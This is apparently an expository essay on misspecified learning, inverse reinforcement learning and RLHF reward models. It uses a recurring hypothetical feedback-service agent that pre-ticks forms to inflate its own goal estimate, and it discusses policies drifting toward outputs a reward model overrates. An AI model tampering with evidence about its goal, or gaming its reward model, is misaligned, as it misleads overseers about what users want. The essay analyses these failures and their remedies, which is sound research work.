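| What the learner believes | Bet it prefers | Expected gain per unit staked | Actual average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split between 5% and 60% (before any toss) | Tails | +0.35 | +0.4 |
| 60% (after many tosses) | Heads | +0.2 | −0.4 |
| 5% (the hypothesis it rejected) | Tails | +0.9 | +0.4 |

The learner would have done better if it had never looked at the coin. This doesn't contradict Good's theorem that free information never hurts, because the theorem calculates the benefit using the learner's own probabilities. KL divergence doesn't depend on what the learner will use the hypothesis for. It is large when a hypothesis gives a low probability to something common. The 5% hypothesis is closer to the truth in percentage points than the 60% hypothesis, but its KL divergence is larger because heads come up six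 times as often as it predicts.

The learner may never settle if two hypotheses are equally close to the truth. Suppose the coin is fair and the learner allows only a 25% or 75% chance of heads. Each toss multiplies or divides the odds between the two hypotheses by three, so the odds swing without limit in both directions, and the learner repeatedly goes from being nearly certain of one hypothesis to being nearly certain of the other. Berk also gives an example in which the probabilities never converge.

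In an agent with two models, all this applies to each model separately. With enough honest answers, the planning model P and the goal model Q will converge only if both allow the truth. Suppose a coin lands heads 30% of the time, and P allows that value but Q allows only 5% and 60%. After the same tosses, P settles on 30% and Q on 60%. A trader can then exploit the difference between their prices for a bet on heads indefinitely, because with more tosses each model puts more probability on the value it has settled on.

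### When the agent's actions produce the data

What an agent learns often depends on what it does, so a wrong belief can lead to actions whose results support that belief. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) defines a stable state for such an agent. The agent's strategy must be optimal given its belief, and its belief must give positive probability only to the hypotheses closest to the truth in KL divergence, with each action's results weighted by how often the agent takes it. If the agent's behaviour settles down, it settles into such an equilibrium.

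One of their examples is a worker who faces a progressive income tax but thinks a single rate applies at every income. *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025) gives a numerical version. Low effort earns an income of 1, taxed at an average of 25%. High effort earns 2, taxed at an average of 50%, and the effort lowers the worker's payoff by 0.4.

| Effort | True payoff | Payoff if the rate were 25% throughout | Payoff if the rate were 50% throughout |
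|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| High | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

Low effort is better, but a worker who tries it learns that the rate is 25% and decides to work harder. With high effort, the worker learns that the rate is 50% and has no reason to go back, because low effort now seems to be worth only 0.5. The worker correctly forecasts the payoff of high effort and is wrong only about the payoff of low effort.

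A wrong model can also be harmless. Esponda and Pouzo compare this worker with one who fits a straight line to the tax bills, assuming a fixed amount plus a constant rate on income. This model is also wrong, because the true schedule is curved. But under their assumptions, the fitted slope equals the average tax on an extra unit of income around the worker's income level, and the worker needs only that to choose the best effort.

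In another of their examples, an instructor praises or criticises students before they perform again. Each performance is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so feedback makes no difference. But below-average performances tend to precede better ones, and the instructor thinks criticism caused the improvement. Suppose criticising a good performance, or praising a bad one, lowers the instructor's payoff by 1.81 times the performance's distance from the average. In equilibrium, the instructor criticises every performance below 1, or 84% of them. Criticised students then improve by 0.29 on average and praised students get worse by 1.53, which seems to justify the policy.

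The behaviour of agents that learn with a misspecified model doesn't always settle, as Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto point out in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019). When it does, learning may have made their decisions steadily worse along the way. *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2018) gives conditions under which this happens to people who overestimate their own ability and blame disappointing results on their circumstances.

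For example, suppose a shopkeeper's profit equals skill plus demand, minus half the gap between stock and demand. Demand is 10, but the shopkeeper can't observe it directly. The shopkeeper's skill is 5, but the shopkeeper is sure it is 6. A stock of 10 earns a profit of 15 instead of the expected 16, so the shopkeeper concludes that demand is 9.33 and stocks that much. Profit falls to 14.67, so the shopkeeper lowers the estimate of demand to 8.89. If the shopkeeper keeps adjusting to the latest profit, stock falls towards 8 and profit towards 14. At that point the shopkeeper expects a profit of 6 + 8 = 14 and gets it, and so has no reason to change the estimate again.

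None of these people gains from being misled, but an agent with two models may, and this changes its best strategy. Suppose the feedback service can learn what share of its users are satisfied, but its goal model, Q, still treats every form as honest. If the service satisfies 70% of users and sends out blank forms, Q correctly learns that the share is 70%. If it sends out pre-ticked forms, 95% come back ticked. The highest rate possible under Q is 90%, the rate for satisfied users, so the closest hypothesis is that every user is satisfied. A service that foresees this will prefer the pre-ticked form. Berk's theorem still tells us where Q ends up, but the agent now uses P to choose the data for their effect on Q.

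### People who misread their own motives

Interpreting behaviour with a goal model requires an assumption about why people act. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2025), in *Misinterpreting Yourself*, study people who make wrong assumptions about their own motives. Each period, a person receives a signal about how worthwhile some activity is and acts on it according to their true motives. Later, they remember the action but not the signal. They infer the signal from the action, assuming their motives were better than they really were, and use the result to decide what to do next.

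Suppose a student chooses how many hours to spend at parties each month. Given the student's motives, the best number of hours is the enjoyment per hour minus the product of the future harm per hour and the weight the student puts on the future. The harm is 5 and the enjoyment averages 10. The student can't observe this month's enjoyment beforehand, so estimates it by averaging a belief about parties in general with this month's signal. The student puts a weight of 0.6 on the future but believes it is 0.8.

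| Student | Belief about average enjoyment | Average hours at parties |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the future full weight | 10 | 5 |
| Really has the weight of 0.8 | 10 | 6 |
| Has a weight of 0.6 and knows it | 10 | 7 |
| Has a weight of 0.6 and believes it is 0.8, after learning | 12 | 8 |

At first, the student expects to spend 6 hours at parties and spends 7. The harm should have held the student back by 0.8 × 5 = 4 hours but did so by only 0.6 × 5 = 3. To explain the extra hour, the student concludes that the signal was 2 higher than it really was, since the signal has only half the weight in the decision. Every remembered signal is too high by the same amount, so the student comes to believe that parties are worth 12 an hour. In general, with a true weight β, a believed weight β̃, a harm κ and a share l of the estimate that comes from the general belief, the belief settles at

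> true average + (β̃ − β) κ / (1 − l)

The student now goes to more parties than a student with the same motives who is honest about them. Heidhues and colleagues prove that this always happens when the signal and the general belief push the action in the same direction. In such problems, a wrong self-view that affects decisions leaves people worse off even by the standards they wish they had. They also apply the model to someone who claims to be egalitarian, and believes it, but has an unconscious bias against a minority. To account for decisions that favour the majority, this person comes to believe that the minority is less deserving, and then treats its members worse than the bias alone would lead them to.

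The error can also help. If someone keeps putting off work and doesn't realise that impatience is the cause, they may conclude that they are usually busy. They then expect to have less time later than they have on an ordinary day, so they start earlier. In one version of the model, this exactly cancels the effect of their impatience.

After learning, the student correctly expects to spend 12 − 4 = 8 hours, so a test that only compares forecasts with behaviour would not detect the error. The error shows when circumstances change. If the harm doubles to 10, the student expects to cut back to 4 hours but cuts back only to 5. The student explains the difference by deciding that parties are even more enjoyable, at 14 an hour, and gradually returns to 6 hours.

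A study of payday-loan borrowers by Hunt Allcott and colleagues provides some evidence for this. Among inexperienced borrowers, the estimated weight on the future was 0.73, and the weight they believed they had was 0.92. For experienced borrowers, both estimates were 0.86. If people learned the truth about themselves, the believed weight should fall towards the true one. It was lower among experienced borrowers, but the estimated true weight rose by more. Heidhues and colleagues argue that experienced borrowers haven't become more patient, and only look that way because they now predict their behaviour well for the wrong reasons. Experienced borrowers also overestimated how much they would respond to a new incentive to borrow less, as the model predicts. This evidence is suggestive, but the study wasn't designed to test the theory.

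The student is sure of the motives and learns about the world, while a value learner has to learn the motives. But both interpret behaviour with a wrong model of the person and attribute whatever it can't explain to what they are unsure of. The student has no wish to distort the evidence, since the model assumes that people ignore how today's action will affect their later beliefs. A value learner's goal estimate could therefore drift in the same way without any manipulation. Everitt and Hutter's rule, which allows only actions on which the two models' forecasts agree, would not catch the student's mistake, because the forecast and the behaviour match exactly.

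### Learning more slowly

Some misspecified learners don't even find the best hypothesis available to them. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) show this in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, using ordinary regression, which fits a line or curve to data. In their simplest experiment, the right curve is a flat line at zero. About half the data points lie exactly at the origin, and the rest are scattered around the line. The model is misspecified because it treats the scatter as the same everywhere. It gives the flat line a substantial prior probability, but it also includes curves of up to 50 terms. With 100 data points, Bayesian inference produced a wiggly curve that predicted badly.

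In the main experiments, the best model used four variables out of 50 or 100. Bayesian inference did very well when the assumption about scatter was true, but very badly when it was false. The points at the origin caused the problem, even though they looked like the easiest ones to fit. Bayesian inference eventually recovered, but needed far more data with 100 variables than with 50. Grünwald and van Ommen suspect that it would never recover with infinitely many variables.

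This can happen because a Bayesian learner predicts with a weighted blend of its hypotheses, which may fit the data better than any single hypothesis. Here, a blend of complicated curves can imitate scatter that varies from place to place. Bayes' rule gives those curves more weight because of the probabilities they assign to the data, even though they predict the average outcome badly. The known theorems about convergence to the closest hypothesis require conditions that this model doesn't meet.

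The remedy is to raise the probability of the data to a power η, called the learning rate:

> new probability of h ∝ prior probability of h × (probability of the data under h)^η

With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the data don't change the learner's beliefs at all. To choose η, Grünwald and van Ommen forecast each data point from the earlier ones at each candidate rate. They add up the average loss of the individual hypotheses, rather than the loss of the blend, and pick the rate with the smallest total. In the experiment with the flat line, this gave a rate of about 0.4 and much better predictions. When the model was correct, the method did slightly worse than ordinary Bayesian inference. They acknowledge that they chose the data to cause trouble and that nobody yet knows how often real data behave this way.

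Slower updating wouldn't stop the learner with the coin from betting on heads. At η = 0.5, the odds in favour of 60% after 100 tosses are still about 1,100 to one, instead of 1.2 million to one. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*. Once there is enough data for the learner's probabilities to concentrate around one hypothesis, the learning rate has almost no effect on its predictions. Choosing the rate can also be hard. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) shows that one recent method provides no way to distinguish between different rates in a standard linear model.

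Lowering η also does not remove a conflict between two models. If the feedback service's goal model updates with η = 0.5, a tick raises its estimate from 0.5 to 0.75 instead of 0.9. The pre-ticked form is then worth 0.725 and a service that satisfies every user is worth 0.7, so the agent gains less from tampering but still prefers it.

### Decision rules that allow for error

Another approach is to leave the beliefs as they are and choose more cautiously. An agent may be unsure which of its hypotheses is right, or it may suspect that none of them is. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) keeps these two kinds of doubt apart, and credits the decisive step in handling the second to Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*. Let M be the set of hypotheses that the agent takes seriously. In its most tractable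 form, their rule scores an action a by

> V(a) = min over all p of [ Σ p(x) u(a,x) + λ × min over q in M of D(p‖q) ]

The agent considers every distribution p, including those outside M, and finds the one under which the action does worst. Each distribution carries a penalty, λ times its divergence from the nearest hypothesis in M, so distributions far from every hypothesis have little influence. A small λ means that the agent has little trust in its hypotheses. If λ is infinite, the agent judges each action by the hypothesis in M under which it does worst.

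The learner with the coin refuses to bet when both of its hypotheses are in M, whatever the value of λ. Betting on heads would lose 0.9 on average if the 5% hypothesis were true, and betting on tails would lose 0.2 on average if the 60% hypothesis were true. Refusing avoids the 0.4 loss from betting on heads, but it also gives up the 0.4 gain from betting on tails.

If the learner has already settled on 60%, only that hypothesis remains in M, and the formula becomes

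> V(heads) = −λ ln (0.6 e^(−1/λ) + 0.4 e^(1/λ))

This is negative if λ is below about 2.47, so a learner with λ = 2 turns down the bet. It does so even if the coin lands heads 60% of the time, in which case it forgoes an expected gain of 0.2 per unit staked.

Lanzani reduces that price by letting the agent's caution depend on how well its hypotheses have fitted the data so far. The agent averages over its hypotheses instead of taking the worst. In the notation used here, it sets

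> λ = c / (average misfit per observation)

where c is a positive constant. The misfit is the logarithm of how much more probable the data are under the best distribution in a much wider set than under the agent's best hypothesis. For the coin that lands heads 30% of the time, the misfit approaches 0.184, so the learner stops betting on heads if c is below about 0.45. If the coin really does land heads 60% of the time, the misfit approaches zero, λ grows without limit, and the learner takes the bet.

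Lanzani proves that, for any small tolerance, a suitable c gives the agent two guarantees. Its long-run average payoff is at most the tolerance below what it could have guaranteed itself, and if its model is right, it does nearly as well as possible. An ordinary Bayesian can fall short of the first guarantee, and an agent that always assumes the worst can fall short of the second. However, the proof requires that the same hypothesis fit best whatever the agent does, and the right c depends on the problem.

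This kind of caution would help the worker with the progressive tax. Suppose the worker's model allows for random variation in the tax rate, with a variance of 2. Harder work exposes more income to that variation, so a worker who doubts the model works less. If λ is below about 8.6, low effort becomes stable. If λ is between about 8.6 and 30, neither effort level is stable and the worker alternates between them. Lanzani cites survey evidence that about 40% of people hold simplified beliefs like this worker's, but that fewer people act on those beliefs.

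These rules protect an agent against one unreliable model, but they do little about a conflict between two. If the feedback service is cautious about P, it still prefers the pre-ticked form, because that form gives the highest chance of a thumbs-up. If it is cautious about Q, it values a thumbs-up less, but by the same amount whether or not the box was pre-ticked, so it ranks the options in the same order. Caution helps only if the service has an alternative whose value doesn't depend on ticks. Suppose it can give each user a refund that is certainly worth 0.7. Under its original estimates, the service values the pre-ticked form at 0.86 and chooses it over the refund. If it is cautious about Q with λ = 0.4, it values the form at 0.67 and gives the refund instead.

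### Cutting one part of a model off from another

Statisticians sometimes trust one part of a model much more than another. In a drug trial, for example, they may have a good model of how the body absorbs the drug and a doubtful model of what the drug then does to patients. In ordinary Bayesian inference, evidence flows both ways, so errors in the second model can distort the estimated concentration of the drug in the blood. "Cut" inference stops this. Let φ be the quantity that the trusted part estimates from its own data z, and θ the quantity that the doubtful part estimates from data y. The two methods use

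> ordinary inference: p(φ | z, y) × p(θ | φ, y)
>
> cut inference: p(φ | z) × p(θ | φ, y)

The estimate of φ still informs the estimate of θ, but the data y no longer affect φ.

This applies directly to an agent with two models. Suppose the feedback service also interviews some of its users and finds that 70% are satisfied. Under its original goal model, a tick would raise that estimate to 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.03) = 0.95. With a cut, the estimate stays at 0.7, so the service no longer gains anything by pre-ticking the form. It uses the interviews to learn how reliable the ticks are.

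If users ticked the boxes themselves, 0.95 was the right estimate, and the cut made the service discard useful information. A service that still prices bets on ticks with its full model can also lose money to the three-bet strategy, because it won't update on a tick in the way its own probabilities require. It gives a tick a probability of 0.66, so on a $1 ticket it would be certain to lose 0.66 × (0.95 − 0.70), or about 17 cents.

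The designers also have to know which part of the model they can trust. If the service can influence what people tell the interviewers, it has an incentive to tamper with the interviews instead of the forms. And if the interviewers ask the wrong questions, the estimate will stay wrong however many forms are ticked honestly.

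## Goals inferred under one picture of the world and pursued under another

The feedback service estimates its goal from forms and interviews. Other systems use inverse reinforcement learning to infer a goal from what a person does. They start with a policy, such as the way someone drives to work, and look for a reward function that explains it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a policy that scores well. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare inverse reinforcement learning to the economists' idea of revealed preferences. Biologists have used it to study animals, and engineers use it when the right reward function is hard to write down.

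Inferring people's goals from their actions requires a behavioural model, an assumption about how goals lead to actions. One common model assumes people always choose the best action. Another, Boltzmann rationality, assumes they choose action a with a probability proportional to e^(β × value of a), where a larger β means fewer mistakes. The value of an action depends on the results the person expects, so a behavioural model has to include that person's picture of the world. Reddy, Dragan and Levine point out in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) that most algorithms assume this picture is correct.

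### The driver and the bridge

Suppose a driver can get to work in 10 minutes over a bridge or in 25 minutes by a road around the bay. She wrongly thinks the bridge is closed, so she takes the long road every day. An observer who assumes she knows the bridge is open will infer that the long road is worth at least 15 extra minutes to her. A self-driving car that has a correct map but uses this estimate of her goal will also take her by the long road.

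| Map the observer thinks she has | What the observer infers from her choice | Route a car with the correct map takes |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge open | She values the long road by at least 15 minutes | The long road |
| Bridge closed | Very little about which road she prefers | The bridge, if most people prefer short trips |

The car's planning model, P, is right about the bridge, and its goal model, Q, would be right about a driver who had the information in P. The car goes wrong, without any tampering, because it uses its own map to interpret a choice the driver made with a different one. The observer in the bottom row avoids this mistake but learns less, since a driver who believes only one road is usable reveals little about her goals by taking it.

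Allowing for random mistakes doesn't help. If β is 0.2 per minute, a driver who cares only about time takes the long road by mistake on about 5% of days. Ten long trips in a row are almost certainly not all mistakes, so the observer becomes more confident in the wrong goal. It may even infer that she dislikes bridges in general, and the car will then avoid bridges in other cities.

### Evidence from people

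In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) tested whether false beliefs like the driver's affect what people teach a machine. Their randomised trial had 211 participants, most of them undergraduates. The participants helped plan routes for a character called Elfie, who wants to reach a cookie without falling into a hole. Half the instructions described the ground as stable, and the other half described it as slippery near the holes. Elfie's goal was always the same, and nobody saw Elfie move. Each participant gave feedback by choosing between two routes, redrawing a route, and placing obstacles to interrupt one.

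Participants who read that the ground was stable favoured routes closer to the holes, by about one standard deviation. An algorithm based on the assumption that everyone knew the ground was stable would infer that the other participants prefer longer routes. Shaheen and colleagues also asked participants how likely Elfie was to slip. The change in these answers accounted for a third of the shift in feedback when the pictures showed ice, and for just over half when they showed grass. The three kinds of feedback gave similar results, so switching between them wouldn't solve the problem.

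The participants' stated beliefs did not account for the rest of the shift. Some participants may have done what they thought the instructions called for, although Shaheen and colleagues worded these as descriptions of the ground, not commands. The false belief was also extreme, and the world was very simple. The trial is good evidence that beliefs affect feedback, but we can't infer from it how large the effect would be for a real driver, and nobody trained an agent on the feedback to see what it would do.

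### What a mismatch costs

Earlier work had estimated the damage mathematically. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, considered a learner that watches an expert whose world works slightly differently, such as someone driving another kind of car. They compared this learner with one whose expert acts in the learner's own world, and proved that the mismatch costs at most

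> γ R / (1 − γ)² × d

Here γ is the discount factor, which shrinks a reward for each step of delay, and R is the largest size a reward can have. For each action in each state, we add up the differences between the two worlds' probabilities for what happens next, and d is the largest of these totals.

The simplest example has a good state worth 1 per step for ever and a bad state worth −1 per step for ever. In the learner's world, one action always leads to the good state and another to the bad one. In the expert's world, the first action has a small probability, say 10%, of failing and leading to the bad state. The expert always aims for the good state but ends up in the bad one 10% of the time. The learner's algorithm matches how often the expert visits each state, so the learner deliberately chooses the bad state 10% of the time.

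With γ = 0.9, the learner scores 7.2 instead of 9, a loss of 1.8. Since d is 0.2, the bound is 18, which is the difference between always reaching the good state and always reaching the bad one. In this case the bound is ten times the actual loss and excludes no possible loss. Viano and colleagues call their bound tight, and the loss grows in proportion to d, as it does in the bound.

Viano and colleagues train the learner against an opponent that sometimes takes over and makes the worst possible move. In this example, an opponent that takes over 10% of the time produces all the expert's accidents, and the learner always aims for the good state. They tested the method in five grid worlds, where up to 20% of the expert's moves landed on a random square. As the expert's world became noisier than the learner's, the standard method did worse, while the robust one performed almost as well as an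 agent that knew the true reward. The robust method did slightly worse when the expert's world had little noise. Its main results also use the best of four settings for the opponent, so a designer needs a rough idea of the mismatch beforehand. The method wouldn't help the driver, because her detour isn't an accident.

*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) gives a bound for an agent that can't observe the whole state and learns from people's choices between alternatives. One term of the bound shrinks as the agent collects more choices. Another depends on the agent's errors about the hidden state, which come from its inexact model of the environment, and collecting more choices doesn't remove this term.

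### Which errors an observer can afford

Viano and colleagues put a bound on the loss from one kind of error. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which errors in a behavioural model are harmless. An error meets their weaker standard if the inferred goal has the same best policies as the true one, and their stricter standard if it also ranks all policies in the same order.

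| Behavioural model | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| People always act optimally | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if people might take any action and are likeliest to take the best | A wrong β |
| People trade reward against randomness (maximum causal entropy) | Some, with no simple description | A wrong weight on randomness |

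An observer can be quite wrong about how often a person makes mistakes and still do well. But under all three models, the observer does badly if it is wrong about how the world responds to actions or how heavily the person discounts the future.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that a nearly correct picture of the world does not guarantee that an observer will infer a nearly correct goal. They had presumed in 2022 that it would lead to one. The paper measures the distance between two goals on a scale from 0, when the goals rank all policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in opposite ways. If the observer's picture of the world is even slightly wrong, the distance between the inferred goal and the true one can't be guaranteed to be below 0.5.

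For example, suppose an observer believes that a ferry runs on half of all days and sees that a commuter is indifferent to trying it. She might be indifferent because the ferry makes no difference to her, or because she gains 1,000 when it runs and loses 1,000 when it doesn't, which average to zero. If the ferry runs on 51% of days, those gains and losses make trying it worth 0.51 × 1,000 − 0.49 × 1,000 = 20, and higher stakes would make it worth more. The observer can't rule out such goals, so a tiny error about the ferry can lead to a large error about what she should do.

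A sensible observer would choose the first explanation, so this result describes the worst case. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the set of possible goals might avoid that case, as long as the true goal stays in the set. Simulations in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) were more encouraging. The simulated people underestimated how often their moves would go astray. When this changed their behaviour only a little, the error in the inferred reward was also small. The change in behaviour predicted that error better than the size of the false belief did. Skalse and Abate object that the study's theory assumes that only one reward function fits best, which is rarely true, and that its measure of distance can count two goals as close even when they call for opposite behaviour.

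Both results seem right about different things. A false belief that barely affects behaviour usually does little harm if the possible goals are simple. The driver's belief about one bridge changes her whole route, so the encouraging result doesn't apply to it.

### Why behaviour leaves beliefs and goals entangled

An obvious solution is to infer the driver's beliefs along with her goal. Let p be her probability that the bridge is closed, and let b be the number of minutes by which she values the long road. If she drove to a closed bridge, she would have to turn back, and the trip would take 40 minutes. She therefore expects the bridge route to take 10(1 − p) + 40p = 10 + 30p minutes, and she takes the long road if

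> b + 30p > 15

The observer can infer from her choice only that this sum is greater than 15. She may be sure the bridge is closed and have no preference between the roads, or she may know it is open and love the view. If she sometimes made random mistakes, an observer who knew β could work out the exact sum from how often she took each road, but still couldn't separate b from p. A decision theorist couldn't learn a surgeon's beliefs from his bets for the same reason, since a difference in probability can be offset by a difference in utility.

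The problem gets worse if the observer also has to learn how the person reasons. According to Skalse and Abate, Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that an observer who prefers the simplest overall explanation will always find degenerate ones. For instance, the observer could decide that the driver reasons perfectly and wants to do exactly what she does. In *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, Gong and Zhang (2020) reply that the proof applies when the reasoning process is unknown, and that fixing the process limits which pairs of beliefs and goals fit. They concede that the ambiguity remains even then. The driver is an example, since the formula assumes we know exactly how she reasons.

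Watching her in a second situation can resolve the ambiguity. Suppose roadworks make turning back slower, so that a trip to a closed bridge would take 70 minutes. The sum is then b + 60p. If the observer finds the first sum is 30 and the second is 60, then p must be 1 and b must be 0. This works only if her beliefs and tastes haven't changed between the two situations. A simpler test is to tell her the bridge is open and see which way she goes.

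A person's false belief can help an observer who knows about it infer what the person wants. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person near a hole with two rewards beyond it. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward is larger, but an optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one, so the observer can tell which one they want.

### Learning the map before the goal

Reddy and colleagues separated beliefs from goals by learning them in two stages. They first watched people perform tasks whose goals were known, and fitted a model of what each person thought their actions would do. They then used this model to infer goals in new tasks. The driver's observer could fit such a model by watching her on days when she is late for a flight and cares only about time. One task isn't enough in general, because any behaviour fits a model in which the person expects every action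 to lead straight to the target. In a simulated grid, the researchers scrambled the person's controls, so that the "left" button might move them down. The two-stage method recovered the reward, but standard inverse reinforcement learning did not. A method that inferred beliefs and rewards together did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method.

Reddy and colleagues also tested the approach on 12 people playing the spacecraft-landing game *Lunar Lander*. The players crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. The algorithm inferred that their actions would have made more sense if the game ran more slowly. It then estimated where each player expected the craft to go next and fired the thruster that would take it there. With this help, players landed more often and crashed less. Their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25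 on a seven-point scale. The assistance also slowed the craft by 30%, which might have helped anyone, so the better landings are only indirect evidence that the algorithm had correctly inferred the players' beliefs.

Gong and Zhang tried to infer people's preferences and beliefs together from their ratings of a robot. In their simulation, a person thought the robot's "up" and "down" commands were reversed. Methods that assumed the person's beliefs were correct learned nearly the opposite of the person's preferences, while the joint method got the pattern of preferences right. But the simulated ratings followed the same formula that the joint method assumed, which made the task easier.

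Their user study involved a robot that fetches coffee and can carry an umbrella in the rain, at the risk of spilling the coffee. One group rated a humanoid robot and the other rated a wheeled one, with 12 usable responses per group. People said they cared more about the humanoid getting wet. They also thought it was more likely to spill the coffee, although the researchers had made it less likely to. The joint method also inferred that people cared more about the humanoid getting wet, while a version that assumed people's beliefs were correct inferred the opposite. The study shows that this mistake can happen with real people, but it had too few participants to show how common the mistake is.

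*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) extends the idea to people who evaluate AI systems. It models what an evaluator believes the system did and characterises the ambiguity that remains.

### A goal written for an older model

The same agent can also hold the two pictures of the world at different times, if it replaces the model in which its goal was defined. In an example from de Blanc, an agent has to keep a room at a certain temperature, and it defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If it then learns quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects.

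The proposed solution is to translate the new model's states into the old one's. Let φ(o | s) be the probability with which the new state s corresponds to the old state o. The value of a new state is then

> U_new(s) = Σ φ(o | s) U_old(o)

To find φ, the method also looks for a second translation in the opposite direction. With a good pair, an agent can translate a new state into the old model, predict an action's effect there, and translate the result back. The translated result should match the new model's prediction. The same should work starting from the old model, and the models' predictions of sensor readings should also match. The method measures each mismatch by KL divergence and picks the pair of translations with the smallest total.

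In the paper's example, an agent wants to stand at the right end of a corridor that it thinks is four squares long. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The best of ten computer searches matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one, and split the new middle square about evenly between the two old inner squares, so the agent still wants to stand at the right end.

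This is an easy case because the agent can identify the right end in both models. If it had wanted to stand one square to the left of that end, the same translation would give the fourth square a value of 1 and the middle square about 0.5, but the original goal doesn't determine whether the middle square should get half the value. The paper calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

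A translation based on structure also preserves how the old model worked, which may not be what its designers meant. In the feedback service, users' own ticks and pre-ticked boxes both look like the old model's single category, so the method would probably give both that category's full value.

### World models trained for accuracy

An agent with the right goal can still plan badly if its model of the world is inaccurate about the things that matter for that goal. In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns a model that predicts its environment, then uses the predictions to plan. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) pointed out that the model is trained to predict accurately, without regard to which predictions the planner will rely on to earn reward.

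Suppose a map of 1,000 roads is 99.9% accurate, and its only error is a bridge that no longer exists. Another map of the same roads is 95% accurate, but its 50 errors are all in dead ends that nobody uses. The second map is better for planning, because a planner using the first will send every trip across the river to the missing bridge, which looks like the quickest way over.

Planners tend to choose plans that their model overestimates, because they compare many plans and pick the one that looks best. If 100 plans are all worth 0, and the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking plan will seem to be worth about 2.5 on average. This overestimate grows as the agent considers more plans.

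A model with limited capacity also can't get everything right. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a model that predicts images. It may capture the background, which fills most of the picture, at the expense of a small moving object that the agent needs to control. The learner in Berk's setting had a similar problem when it settled on the hypothesis closest to the truth and lost money betting on it. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, reports that a model's accuracy often doesn't correlate with the quality of the actions it leads to.

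One remedy is to train the model and the policy on the same objective. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) derived such an objective in *Mismatched No More*, a lower bound on the reward the agent can expect. A classifier learns to tell real events from the model's predictions. The model learns to make predictions that look real, and the policy learns to avoid states where the predictions look false. An algorithm loosely based on this objective performed about as well as earlier methods, and better on some tasks where exploration is difficult. An agent trained this way is less likely to plan a route over a bridge that exists only in its model, though it may also avoid places its model hasn't learned about.

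The mismatch matters more if the agent's situation will change. According to *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), it is often acceptable in an agent with a single task, whose model only has to fit the situations that its current policy leads to, but it becomes critical when the environment changes. The car that has misread its driver's goal could have the same problem. If it learns from its own trips, it will learn the long road in detail and almost nothing about the bridge. Its model will then be least accurate when the long road floods, or when the driver finds out that the bridge is open and asks to use it.

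## When a policy leaves the data its reward model was trained on

Like the car that has learned only the long road, a reward model can have gaps in what it has learned, because people judge only a sample of outputs, usually from one policy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), engineers then train a new policy to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly, and those outputs may be unlike any that people judged.

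### From comparisons to a policy

As Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama explain in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), RLHF for a language model usually has three steps. First, engineers train the model to imitate examples of good answers. This gives the original policy, π_ref. Next, the original policy writes two answers to each of many prompts, and a person picks the better one. Engineers fit a reward model r to these choices, using an assumption called the Bradley–Terry model:

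> P(person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If answer A scores 2 points more than answer B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 5 to every answer's score doesn't change the predictions.

In the third step, reinforcement learning starts from a copy of the original policy and looks for the policy π that maximises

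> average r − β × D(π‖π_ref)

The second term, the KL penalty, keeps the new policy close to the original one, whose outputs people have judged. A larger β keeps it closer.

The reward model corresponds to Q, because it turns people's comparisons into an estimate of what they want. The policy corresponds only loosely to P, because it only maps prompts to outputs. Training can make a high-scoring answer more likely without teaching the policy to predict the score, just as Q-learning needed no forecasts in the career grid. The reward model is usually frozen while the policy trains, so the policy can't shift the estimate by supplying new evidence, the way the feedback service does with pre-ticked forms. But it can move towards outputs that the reward model already overrates.

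*The Alignment Ceiling* (2023) treats this as a form of the objective mismatch found in model-based reinforcement learning. It describes a possible mismatch among three parts instead of two: reward model training, policy training, and the tests that people run on the finished system.

### How a rare error takes over

The policy that maximises the objective has an exact formula. For each prompt, it gives answer y the probability

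> π*(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve the formula for r(y) and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes β ln Z − β × D(π‖π*). This is largest when the divergence is zero, so when π equals π*.

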